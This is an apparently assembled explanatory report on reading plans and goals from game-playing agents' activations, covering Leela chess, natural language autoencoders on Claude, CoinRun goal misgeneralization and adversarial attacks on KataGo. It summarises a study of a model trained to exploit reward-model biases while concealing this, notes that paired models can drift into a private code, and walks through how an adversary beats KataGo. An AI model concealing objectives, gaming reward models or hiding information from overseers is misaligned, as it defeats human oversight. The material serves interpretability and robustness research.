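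The last candidate is a probe's readout confirmed by intervention. It fits the definition of a plan best, because the probe finds the sequence and the intervention shows that the sequence affects the agent. This label can still mislead, because in many puzzles Leela doesn't play the winning move even though its activations represent the winning line and interfering with that representation lowers the move's probability.

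The table applies all five labels to the position with the rook on g3. Some entries are inferences, because Sandmann and colleagues report the network's outputs for this position but not the search or the probe.

| Source of the label | What it gives for this position | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Engine's principal variation | Rook takes g7, Black recaptures, queen takes h4 | Reported |
| Moves Leela goes on to play | King to f1, then a move that depends on Black's reply | First move reported |
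| Leela's choices along the engine's line | King to f1 at first, but queen takes h4 once the rook has captured | Second move inferred |
| Leela's search tree | Rook takes g7 | Inferred from similar puzzles |
| Probe confirmed by intervention | Queen takes h4 as the third move | Inferred from similar puzzles |

### Winning moves that Leela finds and then drops

The disagreement is easier to understand layer by layer. To read out the move that Leela prefers after, say, layer 10, Sandmann and colleagues set the output of every later attention and feed-forward step to zero. They keep the later steps that rescale the activations, because the policy head expects rescaled input. The method has no trained parts. This matters because a readout trained to reproduce the network's final output, as other researchers have used, would tend to hide the disagreements of interest here.

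To test whether the intermediate preferences are meaningful, the researchers had the 15 layers, numbered 0 to 14, play each other. A player that used only the input to the first layer had a rating of 351 Elo. The rating rose to 1082 after layer 10, 1670 after layer 13 and 2268 for the full network. Move rankings have almost no correlation with the final ranking until the last few layers, so these layers reorganise Leela's preferences rather than merely sharpen them.

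Sandmann and colleagues use the term "forgotten puzzles" for puzzles in which an intermediate layer selects the winning move but the full network doesn't. The table tracks the rook position and a second one, in which Black can capture on f1 with the queen and force checkmate on the next move.

| Read out after | Rook takes g7 (wins the queen) | King to f1 | Queen takes f1 (forces mate) | Queen to c8 |
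|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 | 53.0% | 0.1% | 45.7% | 0.0% |
| Layer 5 | 63.7% | 0.3% | 66.5% | 0.0% |
| Layer 10 | 82.7% | 0.3% | 59.3% | 0.0% |
| Layer 12 | 80.7% | 6.2% | 88.3% | 0.1% |
| Layer 13 | 50.8% | 30.4% | 30.6% | 2.4% |
| Final output | 31.6% | 53.0% | 5.8% | 37.0% |

Such cases are common. The researchers applied the filters from Jenner and colleagues' look-ahead study and found 23,601 puzzles that Leela solves and 8,648 that it forgets. For the forgotten puzzles, they also required Leela to assign more than 50% probability to each of the solver's remaining moves when given the positions reached by correct play. Leela can therefore finish all 8,648 combinations once the correct first move has been played for it.

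The winning move begins a sacrifice in 87.3% of these puzzles. In 68.3%, Leela plays a quiet move, one that neither captures nor gives check. Almost half of the winning lines end in checkmate. In 63.4% of the puzzles, the winning move still ranks first after the last layer's attention step and loses that rank only in the final feed-forward step. The researchers found forgotten puzzles in Leela networks of several sizes and generations, but studied the causes in only one network.

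To test whether a failure of look-ahead explains the forgotten puzzles, Sandmann and colleagues repeated the three look-ahead experiments on them. Patching the landing square of the third move again had an outsized effect in the middle and late layers. Bilinear probes identified the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. (The probes also did worse on forgotten puzzles with a random network, so these puzzles may be harder for them.) The researchers then zeroed the single attention weight in layer 12 that carries information from the third move's landing square to the first's. In 61.6% of forgotten puzzles, this had a larger effect than zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights together. In the puzzle with the queen capture on f1, zeroing the single weight lowered the capture's final probability from 5.8% to 1.0%.

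So Leela looks ahead in these positions, at least in the sense that it represents the winning line and the line affects the probabilities. It is less certain that look-ahead put the winning move on top in the middle layers. In both positions above, the winning move is a capture with check, and it already has about half of the probability after layer 0, when the squares have exchanged information only once. The early layers generally give captures higher probability, and 77.9% of the winning moves in the forgotten puzzles are captures. The researchers tested this on puzzles where patching had detected look-ahead and the winning move was still on top after layer 13. Cutting the single attention weight removed the move from the top in 29.9% of them. It stayed on top in the other 70%, which could be due to other look-ahead components or to simpler preferences.

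### Does caution explain the dropped moves?

Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the late layers favour safe play. To measure this, they scored concepts such as king safety with Stockfish's older, hand-written rules and calculated how much each layer's preferred moves would change the score:

Δc = Σ π(m) · [c(after m) − c(before m)]

Here π(m) is the probability that the layer gives to move m, and c is the concept's score. If a layer gives 60% to a move that raises king safety by 20 points and 40% to one that lowers it by 10, its preference for king safety is 8. Early and middle layers put more weight on moves that create threats and expose the opponent's king. Later layers increasingly favour moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats.

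The researchers then steered Leela away from caution. On ordinary positions, they calculated which direction in the activations would most increase the full network's preference for a concept, and averaged the results into one vector, g. They added or subtracted this vector while Leela worked on puzzles:

h′ = h + α · H · g / ‖g‖

In this formula, h is the activation vector, H is the average length of such vectors at that layer, and α sets the strength and sign of the change. The best setting reduced the emphasis on the opponent's threats at layer 13, with α at −0.5. It recovered 71.7% of the 8,648 forgotten puzzles, which the researchers had not used to choose the setting. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, Leela solved 519 it had previously failed, but failed 129 it had previously solved. Random vectors helped much less.

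This is good evidence that caution contributes to the problem. It doesn't show that caution suppressed a finished solution in each recovered puzzle, because the same setting also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles that no layer had solved before. Steering seems to make Leela play more boldly overall, and puzzles tend to reward bold play. Sandmann and colleagues acknowledge that they can't say precisely how the network implements its caution.

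They also ruled out the explanation that Leela is trained to prefer the cautious move. In 99.4% of the forgotten puzzles, the search that supplies the policy head's training target visits the winning move most. The final output is therefore an error by Leela's training standard. The complete engine usually corrects it with enough search.

### What a truthful decoder should say about these puzzles

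Suppose someone asks a decoder what Leela intends in the position with the rook on g3. The answer "It intends to win the queen" describes what the activations favour after layer 10, but Leela doesn't play that move. "It intends to move its king" gives the right move but omits that the rook capture had the highest probability through most of the network. A more accurate answer would be "Leela will move its king to f1. Up to layer 13 its activations favoured taking on g7 with the rook, and the last layer reversed this."

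The decoder could add that Leela represents the queen capture on h4 if a probe and an intervention had confirmed it for this position. Whether that capture counts as part of Leela's plan depends on how strictly we read the definition. In a forgotten puzzle, the line Leela represents influences the probabilities but not the move it plays. A dataset could separately label the move the agent outputs, the later moves it represents, and the effect of removing each representation, which would avoid forcing a yes-or-no judgment.

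A decoder that reads only layer 10 could accurately report the rook capture and still mislead anyone who wanted to know Leela's move. The decoder needs activations from several layers to give the fuller answer, and its output has to identify which layer each statement describes.

The decoder should also use the word "knows" carefully. In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, Leela's value head rates the position after the winning move above the position after Leela's own choice. Those ratings come from running the network again on those later positions, so they don't show that Leela knew the winning move was better when it chose. In the original rook position, the value head gives White a 71.8% chance of losing. Leela's activations favour the winning move for most of the pass, but neither of the network's outputs reflects that the position is won.

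A decoder that said Leela rejected the sacrifice "out of caution" would be applying a general finding to a single case. Before accepting that answer, someone would have to steer Leela in that position and check that it switches to the rook capture.

### Labels from verified Sokoban plans

Sokoban currently offers the cleanest labels because it has no opponent and Bush and colleagues have already redirected DRC by editing its routes. A dataset builder could decode a route with a probe, edit it, and keep the label only if the agent then follows the edited route. A program could write the remaining labels out in words, such as "the box in the corner goes right three squares and then up". Each label would have to record the tick it came from, because the routes change while DRC is still computing.

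If DRC follows a route that a researcher inserted, it can act on information stored in that form, but the route the probe decoded before the edit may still have been incomplete. Bush and colleagues note that the decoded plans often contain flaws, such as a missing arrow at a square the box has to cross. Keeping only the cases where the edit works would also favour plans that are easy to read and change. A decoder trained on those cases might do badly on the rest, and a test set filtered the same way would not reveal the problem.

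If a probe with 160 parameters supplies all the labels, a decoder that learns them perfectly only puts the probe's output into sentences. The decoder would be worth having if it could also answer questions for which there is no probe, but the labels can't be used to check those answers.

### Training without labels

A different approach does away with labels by asking whether a description contains enough information to rebuild the activations. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, applied it to Anthropic's Claude language models. They trained two copies of the model. The first, the verbalizer, receives one activation vector and writes a description of it. The second, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to produce the original vector. Training reduces the squared distance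 between the two vectors:

L = E ‖h − R(z)‖²

Here h is the original vector, z is the description and R(z) is the reconstruction. The reconstructor learns directly from its errors. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with higher rewards for better reconstructions. The researchers report the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 if the reconstructor always produces the average vector and 1 if it is perfect. Their systems reached 0.6 to 0.8. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, Chalnev independently developed a very similar method, Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles.

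This method is attractive for plans because nobody has to know the plan beforehand. It also doesn't prompt the verbalizer with a question. Asking a decoder whether Leela plans to sacrifice the rook suggests an answer. But the formula doesn't require the description to be readable or true.

The descriptions can become unreadable because the two models learn together and can develop a private code. If the verbalizer wrote "blue seven" whenever a rook was about to capture on g7, the reconstructor could learn what that meant, and the reconstruction would be excellent. In early experiments, some systems did degenerate into garbled text while their reconstructions improved. To prevent this, the researchers first trained both models on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to imagine what a language model would be thinking about at the end of a text. They also penalised the verbalizer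 for drifting too far from its starting point. To check for a private code, they paraphrased the finished descriptions, shuffled their parts or translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the words. The writing still got worse during training.

A false detail may lower a description's score very little. Suppose the board accounts for 95% of the variance in an agent's activations and its future moves account for 5%. A description that gives the board perfectly and omits the plan would score 0.95. If it added a wrong plan and the reconstructor used it, the score would be about 0.90. Both scores are higher than those of any of the real systems, so a description can score well overall even when its account of the plan is completely false.

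The Claude descriptions contain many false statements about the text that the model was reading, and the rate of false statements stayed roughly flat throughout training. Statements about general themes were more reliable than specific details. A description might correctly identify a passage about Korean historical records but name a source that the passage never mentions. On average, deleting true statements harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to show whether a single statement was true. Statements that recurred at several neighbouring words were more often true. The researchers have no such checks for statements about what the model was computing, and they note that the verbalizer could draw conclusions that weren't in the activation.

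Another difficulty in chess is that the verbalizer could copy the input and leave the reconstructor to work out the rest. For Claude, a complete copy often wouldn't fit, because the descriptions have fewer than 500 tokens and the training texts are longer. But the current board and the last few moves of a chess game fit in a few dozen tokens, and they determine Leela's activations almost completely. If the reconstructor could imitate Leela's computation, a plain list of the pieces would score close to 1 even if it didn't mention plans.

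A builder could give the reconstructor the board and reward the verbalizer only for how much its description improves the reconstruction. That would help if the reconstructor were too weak to run Leela's computation. The descriptions would then contain whatever was hardest for this reconstructor to compute from the board, which might or might not be the plan.

### Checking a report by what it predicts

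Researchers can also test a description by changing something and seeing whether the agent responds as the description implies. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a rhyming couplet about someone who saw a carrot and "had to grab it". At the end of that line, before Claude had started the second, the description of its activations mentioned a rabbit. They edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They then used the reconstructor to turn the original and edited descriptions into vectors, and added the difference between the two to Claude's activations at that point. When the change was strong enough, Claude stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit" and most often used "mouse" or "house".

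This worked only about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd. A vector built from the word "mouse" might also make Claude more likely to write "mouse" whether or not it had planned the rhyme. Another of their experiments avoids this problem. The instructions to Claude implied a reward for even numbers, while the user asked for an odd one. Claude usually gave an even number. When the researchers edited the description so that even numbers brought a penalty, Claude gave odd numbers more often, although the edit mentioned no particular answer.

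For a chess decoder, a test could run like this:

1. The decoder reports what Leela will play and which later moves this depends on.
2. A second language model receives the report and a proposed change, such as cutting the attention weight from h4 to g7, and predicts how Leela's move probabilities will shift.
3. The researcher makes the change, runs Leela and scores the prediction.
4. The second model repeats the task without the report, and the decoder gets credit only for the improvement.

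The test needs no label for the plan, and it would expose a decoder that gave the engine's line in a forgotten puzzle, because that report predicts the wrong move. But a report can predict well and still be wrong about the mechanism. "DRC takes the shorter route" would predict well in most Sokoban levels, although DRC doesn't measure length. The informative changes are therefore those for which rival explanations predict different results. Changing the board is easier than changing the activations, but Leela then computes everything again for the new position and may form a new plan. If an intervention produces activations unlike any that Leela normally has, Leela's response may reveal little about ordinary play.

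### Planting a plan

Researchers could also create the missing ground truth by training an agent to follow a plan they chose. For example, they might further train a chess network to bring a rook to the h-file within ten moves after a particular opening, provided this doesn't lose material. A copy without the extra training would serve as a comparison. The decoder's builders would learn the plan only after submitting the decoder's reports.

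However, the researchers would know only what they had trained the agent to do, not how it does it. The network might represent the whole manoeuvre in advance, or learn a separate habit for each position along the way and represent nothing beyond the next move. In the second case, a decoder that reported the planted plan would be wrong but would still pass the test. Researchers would have to use probes and interventions to confirm that the activations represent the later moves. A plan added by a short course of extra training may also be easier to find than one that developed over millions of games of self-play.

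Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran a related test on a language model, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to pursue a hidden objective. Those researchers had trained it on invented documents about 52 biases of reward models (the systems that score a language model's answers during training), and it had learned to exploit 47 of them while concealing this. An AI auditor that had the activation descriptions and could talk to the model was able to find the cause of its strange behaviour without seeing any of the training data.

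Three details limit what this implies for game-playing agents. First, the verbalizer began as a copy of the altered model, so its descriptions of the biases may have come from its own weights and not from the activations it received. A language model that describes a chess network's activations wouldn't have this advantage. Second, the descriptions varied by layer. Those of activations from just before the middle of the model mentioned reward models, while those from two-thirds of the way through named individual biases but not what connected them. Third, the planted objective was a lasting tendency that showed up in many conversations, whereas a plan is a particular sequence of actions, so a method that finds such an objective may not find a plan.

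## Can a decoder report what the agent is trying to achieve?

A description of an agent's plan covers one line of play, so a researcher can test it by editing the agent's internal representation of that line and watching what the agent does. A description of its goal covers many more situations. For example, saying that an agent is trying to collect a coin implies something about how it will act when the coin is behind it, out of reach or missing, including in levels it has never played. No single level can confirm that, so correct labels for goals are even harder to obtain than labels for plans.

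### The training reward as a label

An agent's training reward is the obvious label for its goal, but Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) showed in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that this label can be wrong. They trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The player earns 10 points for reaching the coin and none for anything else. In every training level, the coin was at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers placed it randomly, the agents still got past the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

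This is called goal misgeneralization. The agent remains competent in a new situation but pursues something other than what earned the reward. A dataset that labelled this agent as trying to collect the coin would teach a decoder a false answer. Tests on the original levels wouldn't reveal the error, because the coin is at the end of those levels.

Even counting how often an agent gets a moved coin can make it seem to be aiming for the coin when it isn't, since many coins lie on the way to the end of the level. *CoinRun* (2023) reports a later experiment in which an agent trained on the original levels got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, while a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends.

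The same reward can also produce different goals. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels, the agents became much more likely to go for it in the test. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each training level was enough for an agent to find coins anywhere. The reward function was identical in all these cases, so the label "coin" would be right for only some of the agents.

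In another game, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for opening chests, each of which uses up a key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures in the corner of the screen that showed the keys it was carrying.

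An agent may not have a single goal for a decoder to report. Like Leela, the CoinRun agents have a policy and a critic, which estimates future reward. In 950 images from the game, the critic's estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. The researchers then let the agent walk through the end wall. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, but the policy carried on through it in all 114 cases. A decoder would report "reach the wall" if it had learned to describe the critic, and "keep moving right" if it had learned to describe the policy.

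### A maze network with two goals

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) looked for goals directly in the activations of a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese in mazes. In training, the cheese was always in the 5-by-5 area at the top right. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top-right corner.

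The researchers collected 5,239 runs in which the routes to the cheese and the corner split. The network reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. A simple classifier given only three distances, such as how far the cheese was from the split, predicted the outcome with 82.4% accuracy. The choice therefore depends partly on the maze. "Cheese" or "corner" alone would be a poor label, and a better one would say when the network pursues each.

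About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 map of activations. Mini and colleagues found by eye that 11 of them track the position of the cheese. To test whether the network uses these 11 channels, they replaced the channels' activations with those from another maze. This changed the network's preferred move at the split in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place.

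They could also redirect the network by setting one of the 32,768 activations to a high value, which often sent it towards the matching part of the maze and past the real cheese. The researchers measured success by the geometric mean of the probabilities of each step on the direct route to the chosen square. In 13-by-13 mazes without cheese, this was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Putting real cheese on the square worked better still, so the network must have other ways of tracking it. Squares far from the route to the top-right corner were harder to target.

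Mini and colleagues call these channels goal representations. The channels clearly affect where the network goes, but they encode the location of the cheese, and editing them has much the same effect as moving the cheese. A decoder could read that location correctly in a maze where the network is about to ignore the cheese.

Another of their experiments supports the same conclusion. They computed a "cheese vector" by subtracting the activations for a maze without cheese from those for the same maze with cheese. Subtracting this vector from the network's activations made the network much less likely to go to the cheese, and it often behaved as if there were no cheese at that location. Adding the vector had no effect. If the vector encoded how strongly the network pursues cheese, one would expect adding it to increase that pursuit.

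### Many goals fit the same behaviour

Watching an agent may not be enough to determine its goal. Suppose an agent moves along a corridor of five squares, numbered from left to right, and the coin is on square 5 in every training level. The agent's goal could be to reach the coin or to reach the right-hand end.

| Level | Agent starts on | Coin is on | First move if the goal is the coin | First move if the goal is the end |
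|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 2 | 5 | Right | Right |
| Training | 4 | 5 | Right | Right |
| New | 3 | 4 | Right | Right |
| New | 3 | 1 | Left | Right |

The two goals require the same moves and earn the same reward in every training level, so neither the agent's moves nor its rewards there show which goal it has. Moving the coin to square 4 does little to separate the goals, because an agent heading for the end picks it up on the way. The two goals require different moves only in the last level.

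The agent might also value both. Suppose that it gives the coin a weight of w and the end a weight of 1 − w, that a level stops when it reaches either, and that each step of delay multiplies the value by 0.9. With the coin on square 1, it goes left if

w · 0.9^a > (1 − w) · 0.9^b

where a and b are the numbers of steps to the coin and to the end. From square 3, it goes left if w is above 0.50. From square 4, where the end is closer, w has to be above 0.55. An agent that goes left from square 3 and right from square 4 must therefore have a w between those numbers. Neither level alone would have shown that.

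Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how far this method can go. Inverse reinforcement learning is the task of inferring a reward function from behaviour. Some differences between reward functions can never show up. If R is a reward function, then αR + c, with α any positive number and c any constant, leads to the same behaviour everywhere, just as prices in cents and dollars lead to the same purchases. These differences are harmless. Others are hidden only because the observer has seen too few environments, like the difference between the coin and the end of the corridor. Amin and Singh prove that an observer who can freely choose how actions change the environment can remove all differences of this kind with a small number of experiments. (A reward of zero everywhere always remains possible, because it makes any behaviour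 optimal.)

The proof assumes that the agent behaves optimally in every environment. Real agents don't, and Arghal and colleagues consider the proof's assumptions unlikely to hold for language-model agents. If an agent can make mistakes, a step away from the coin may mean that it has another goal or that it misjudged the route.

More data may not help identify an agent's goal if researchers can't freely choose the environments. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, show that several reward functions often fit even unlimited data equally well. But *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that we may not need to single one out if all the remaining candidates lead to the same outcome in the intended use. A decoder could likewise report more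 than one candidate goal. For an agent observed only on the original CoinRun levels, "it is heading for the coin or for the end of the level" would be a better answer than either goal alone.

### What activations could add

Two agents that behave alike in training may compute different things, and their activations could reveal some of those differences. If a network's activations were the same with and without a coin, it couldn't be pursuing the coin. Researchers can also edit activations to simulate situations that would be awkward to build, as Mini and colleagues did when they made the maze network act as though the cheese had moved.

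An agent with one fixed goal may have no activation that represents the goal. A plan changes from level to level, so an agent that has one must represent it somewhere in its activations. A fixed preference for coins, however, can be built into the weights, which turn "the coin is on the left" into "move left". The activations would then contain only the coin's position and the chosen move, and a decoder would have to infer the goal from how the two are related across many levels. A decoder trained on only one agent could also give the right answer every time without using the activations, because the answer never changes.

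The grid-world study by Arghal and colleagues shows how easily the location of a goal can be mistaken for the agent's goal. The agent, GPT-OSS-20B, was told to reach a marked square. The researchers trained a probe to label every square of the grid as the agent, the goal, a wall or open space. It found 83% to 99% of the true goal squares, depending on the size of the grid, but also labelled nearby squares as the goal. Its single best guess was less than two steps off on average, even in the largest grids. The accuracy of the whole map fell from 75% before the agent wrote out its reasoning to 60% afterward. Because the prompt gives the position of the marked square, a probe might find it even in an agent that was heading somewhere else.

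The researchers compared the agent's moves with the best moves on the decoded map, and 82.5% matched. Of the moves that were mistakes on the real map, an average of 57.9% were correct on the decoded one. This suggests many of the mistakes came from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a different goal. The evidence is limited, though, because the agent's moves matched the real map better than the decoded map in nearly all conditions, and because replacing activations to move the goal square changed the agent's choices only when the researchers did it in all layers at once.

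The instruction in the prompt didn't fully describe what the agent pursued. In mazes with a key but no door to open, the agent picked up the key in 17% of runs. When there were two equally short routes and only one contained a useless key, it collected the key in 67.3% of runs. The researchers suspect that the agent has learned to associate keys with progress in games. A decoder that only repeated the instruction would not report the agent's tendency to collect keys.

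Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, tried to measure what the same language model prefers, and not only where it locates things. They used 3,194 decisions in a 9-by-9 grid where the agent needs a key to get through a door. For each state of the game, they averaged the activations and fitted a weighted sum, g, that represents how much the agent values that state. The probability of an action then depends on the value of the state it leads to:

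P(a) = exp(g(state after a)) / Σ exp(g(state after b))

The sum runs over all four possible actions b. On held-out states, activations from before the agent's reasoning predicted its action 29.2% of the time, little better than the 25% expected from guessing. Activations from after the reasoning predicted it 45.2% of the time. The same method predicted the best action according to a planner considerably better. This matters for building decoders, because the activations may reveal more about what the agent ought to do than about what it prefers. Editing the activations also gave the researchers only limited control over the agent's actions.

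### Building agents with known goals

One way to get better labels is to train an agent that receives its goal as an input, such as "go to the red cross" in one episode and "go to the blue ring" in the next. The goal then changes while the network stays the same, so information about the goal has to pass through the activations. But a decoder may simply recover the instruction. Episodes in which the agent goes to a different object from the one it was told to reach would be the most informative.

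Researchers can also train many agents on different rewards. In *Machine Theory of Mind* (2018), an observer network learned to predict what such agents would do next in small grid worlds with four objects. The observer's only input was the agents' past behaviour, but a decoder could answer similar questions from their activations.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, have already produced a suitable family of 298 agents. Each learned to reach an object with a particular colour and shape in a maze, and many then received further training with a second object as the goal. The researchers tested the agents in mazes with two objects, using 276 different pairs and 100 episodes for each pair. They then gave every object a score s for each agent, so that

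P(agent prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s_A − s_B)))

In 89.73% of the pairs left out of the fitting, the scores correctly predicted which object an agent would reach more often. The agents' preferences are therefore consistent enough to use as labels, even though nothing in their training required them to be consistent.

The most recent reward would again be a poor label, because preferences from the first stage of training persisted after the second, and reversing the order of the two stages could change the result significantly. Shape generally mattered more than colour. It would be safer to ask the decoder which of two objects the agent would go to, and to take the correct answer from the 100 episodes.

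The decoder would have to be tested on agents outside its training data, because it could otherwise memorise each network's preferences. It would also need a separate bridge for each network if their activations were unrelated. Brown and Young made their two-stage agents by further training copies of the same 12 networks, so copies of the same network may be similar enough to share a bridge. They also developed a method that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history alone. When that history is known, a decoder would be worth building only if it predicted preferences more accurately than this method.

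The hardest test would compare two agents that had the same reward but learned different goals, because a decoder that had only learned to name the reward would give the same answer for both. CoinRun agents trained with and without a few randomly placed coins are one such pair. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) compares two training methods that could produce others. One trains on random levels, and the other trains on levels chosen for their regret, which is how far an agent falls short of the best possible result. In grid worlds, the second method was more likely to produce agents that pursued the intended goal.

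In chess, a researcher can test which goal an agent has by using positions where different goals favour different moves. Suppose one move leads to a win 60% of the time and a loss 40% of the time, and another leads to a win 30%, a draw 65% and a loss 5% of the time. An agent that only aims to win should play the first. One that counts a draw as half a win should play the second, which is worth 0.625 points on average compared with 0.60. But Leela's tendency towards caution in its last layers could also produce the safer move. Before taking the move as evidence of a goal, a researcher would have to check whether Leela's estimates of the chances are accurate, and repeat the test in many positions.

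### The closest existing system

Nobody appears to have published a trained language decoder that reports the goal of a game-playing agent. LLAMIA generates text about what players were trying to do, but it was trained on comments about human moves, and those comments don't describe Leela's goal.

The nearest result comes from a language model that describes its own activations. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) gave a coding model two to four small tasks to do in order, such as checking a list for palindromes. They identified 122 attention heads that carry information about the next task. Their method, GoalScope, adds up the output of these heads at one token and inserts the result into a second run of the same model, whose prompt does not include the tasks. The model is then prompted to describe the operation under way. The researchers selected the heads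 by optimisation but did not train the model to describe their output.

Another language model judged that about 60% of the descriptions of activations at the end of the preceding line of code matched at least a substantial part of what the model did next. For activations three tokens before the relevant code began, the figure was more than 90%. Inserting the same activations while the model was writing in a different programming language usually made it carry out the same task with different code. This is good evidence that the activations represent what the model will do and not just its next words.

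However, these goals are single steps in a list given in the prompt. When Sen Sharma and colleagues made a broader set of 250 heads read a different task list, the model switched to the task from that list in about 94% of cases. They conclude that the model repeatedly checks the instructions to determine which tasks remain. A chess network has no instructions to check, so a closer comparison is with prompts that contain only examples, such as pairs of words with opposite meanings, from which the model must infer the rule. On 39 tasks of this kind, GoalScope named the rule 36.2% of the time.

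## Can the blind spots of superhuman Go programs test a decoder?

Langosco and colleagues found out what their CoinRun agents were pursuing only after they moved the coin. Decoders need a similar test, because a decoder could read the agent's estimates or analyse the position itself, and these methods give clearly different answers only when the agent is confidently wrong. Suppose KataGo estimates a 99% chance of winning a Go game it can no longer save. A decoder that reads this estimate will answer that KataGo expects to win, while one that analyses the position will answer that KataGo expects to lose.

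Leela's missed mate in one is such a case, but Leela rarely makes that kind of error. KataGo has a blind spot that researchers can reproduce at will, in positions many amateurs judge correctly.

### Groups, liberties, life and death

Go players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a 19-by-19 grid, and each tries to control more of the board. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its liberties. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the group and removes its stones.

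*A Local-Pattern Related Look-Up Table* (2022) defines stones as safe if the opponent can't capture them under optimal play. Go players call such a group alive, and call a group dead if its owner can no longer save it, even if its stones stay on the board for many more moves. A group with two eyes is alive because the opponent would have to fill both to capture it. A stone placed in either eye would have no liberties, and the rules forbid such a move unless it captures something. A group is unsettled if it lives when its owner moves first and dies otherwise.

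### How an adversary learned to beat KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an adversarial policy, an opponent that learns to beat one particular agent by exploiting its errors. The adversary could only place stones or pass, like any other player. The researchers allowed it to run KataGo's network on any position, but not to see the network's weights. The training worked like this:

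1. The adversary starts with random weights and plays against a fixed copy of KataGo.
2. When the adversary searches ahead, it uses its own network to choose its own moves and KataGo's policy head to predict KataGo's replies.
3. It learns only from its own turns, so that it learns to exploit KataGo rather than to imitate it.
4. Once it wins often enough, it faces a later version of KataGo, and eventually versions that search more before each move.

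The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It did so by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. The researchers then prevented KataGo from passing in such situations and trained a new adversary, which found a different weakness.

The new adversary sets up a small group that looks dead. KataGo surrounds it with stones that join into a ring, which the researchers call a cyclic group. The adversary then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. In one game they analyse, the adversary started setting up the inner group at move 20 and began encircling the ring around move 74. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring with moves that a player with a few months' experience might find. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of such a game, and often falls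 only one move before the capture.

The table shows how often the adversary won. A visit is one step of KataGo's search, so more visits mean a more thorough search.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games won by the adversary | Games played |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,048 |
| 4,096 | 95.7% | 1,052 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

With 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. The adversary beats it only because KataGo evaluates the ring incorrectly. The adversary is a poor player in general, and it ranked at about novice level after more than 2,300 games on a public server.

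More search reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. The researchers took five positions from games KataGo had lost, each with a winning move still available, and gave it a billion visits of search. It chose a losing move in all five.

### People who copied the attack

Kellin Pelrine, a member of the team and a strong amateur, studied the adversary's games and then carried out the attack without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He even won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a professional would almost never lose. In the forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, RobertJasiek reports 14 wins in 15 games, and another contributor mentions an intermediate player who also reported success.

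The attack isn't specific to KataGo. In the same thread, KataGo's creator, David Wu, writes that he tested three other Go programs in 2020 or 2021 and that all three misjudged ring-shaped groups in the same way. Because people can recognise and name the pattern, researchers can ask a decoder about it in ordinary Go terms.

### Three defences

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three ways to protect a Go program.

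From December 2022, KataGo's developer started a small share of its training games from hand-made positions with ring-shaped groups (0.08% at first, later a few tenths of a percent). KataGo became very good at beating the original adversary. But Tseng and colleagues then trained that adversary further against the improved networks, and it won again with slightly different rings.

The second defence repeated this process nine times. In each round, KataGo trained until it could beat the latest adversary, and the adversary then trained against the new KataGo. The final KataGo beat all the earlier adversaries but not the last one. It also lost to a separate adversary that had never played the intermediate versions, when KataGo used little search.

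The third defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a transformer. Each layer of a convolutional network mainly combines information from neighbouring points, so information about a distant part of a group takes several layers to arrive. A transformer can connect distant points directly, so it should not have the blind spot if this layer-by-layer processing caused it. Tseng and colleagues trained a transformer that they estimate plays at the level of top humans with enough search, and it lost to the same kind of attack.

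| Defence | Attack | Visits per move by the defended program | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-made positions, network of December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Hand-made positions, network of December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| Hand-made positions, network of May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
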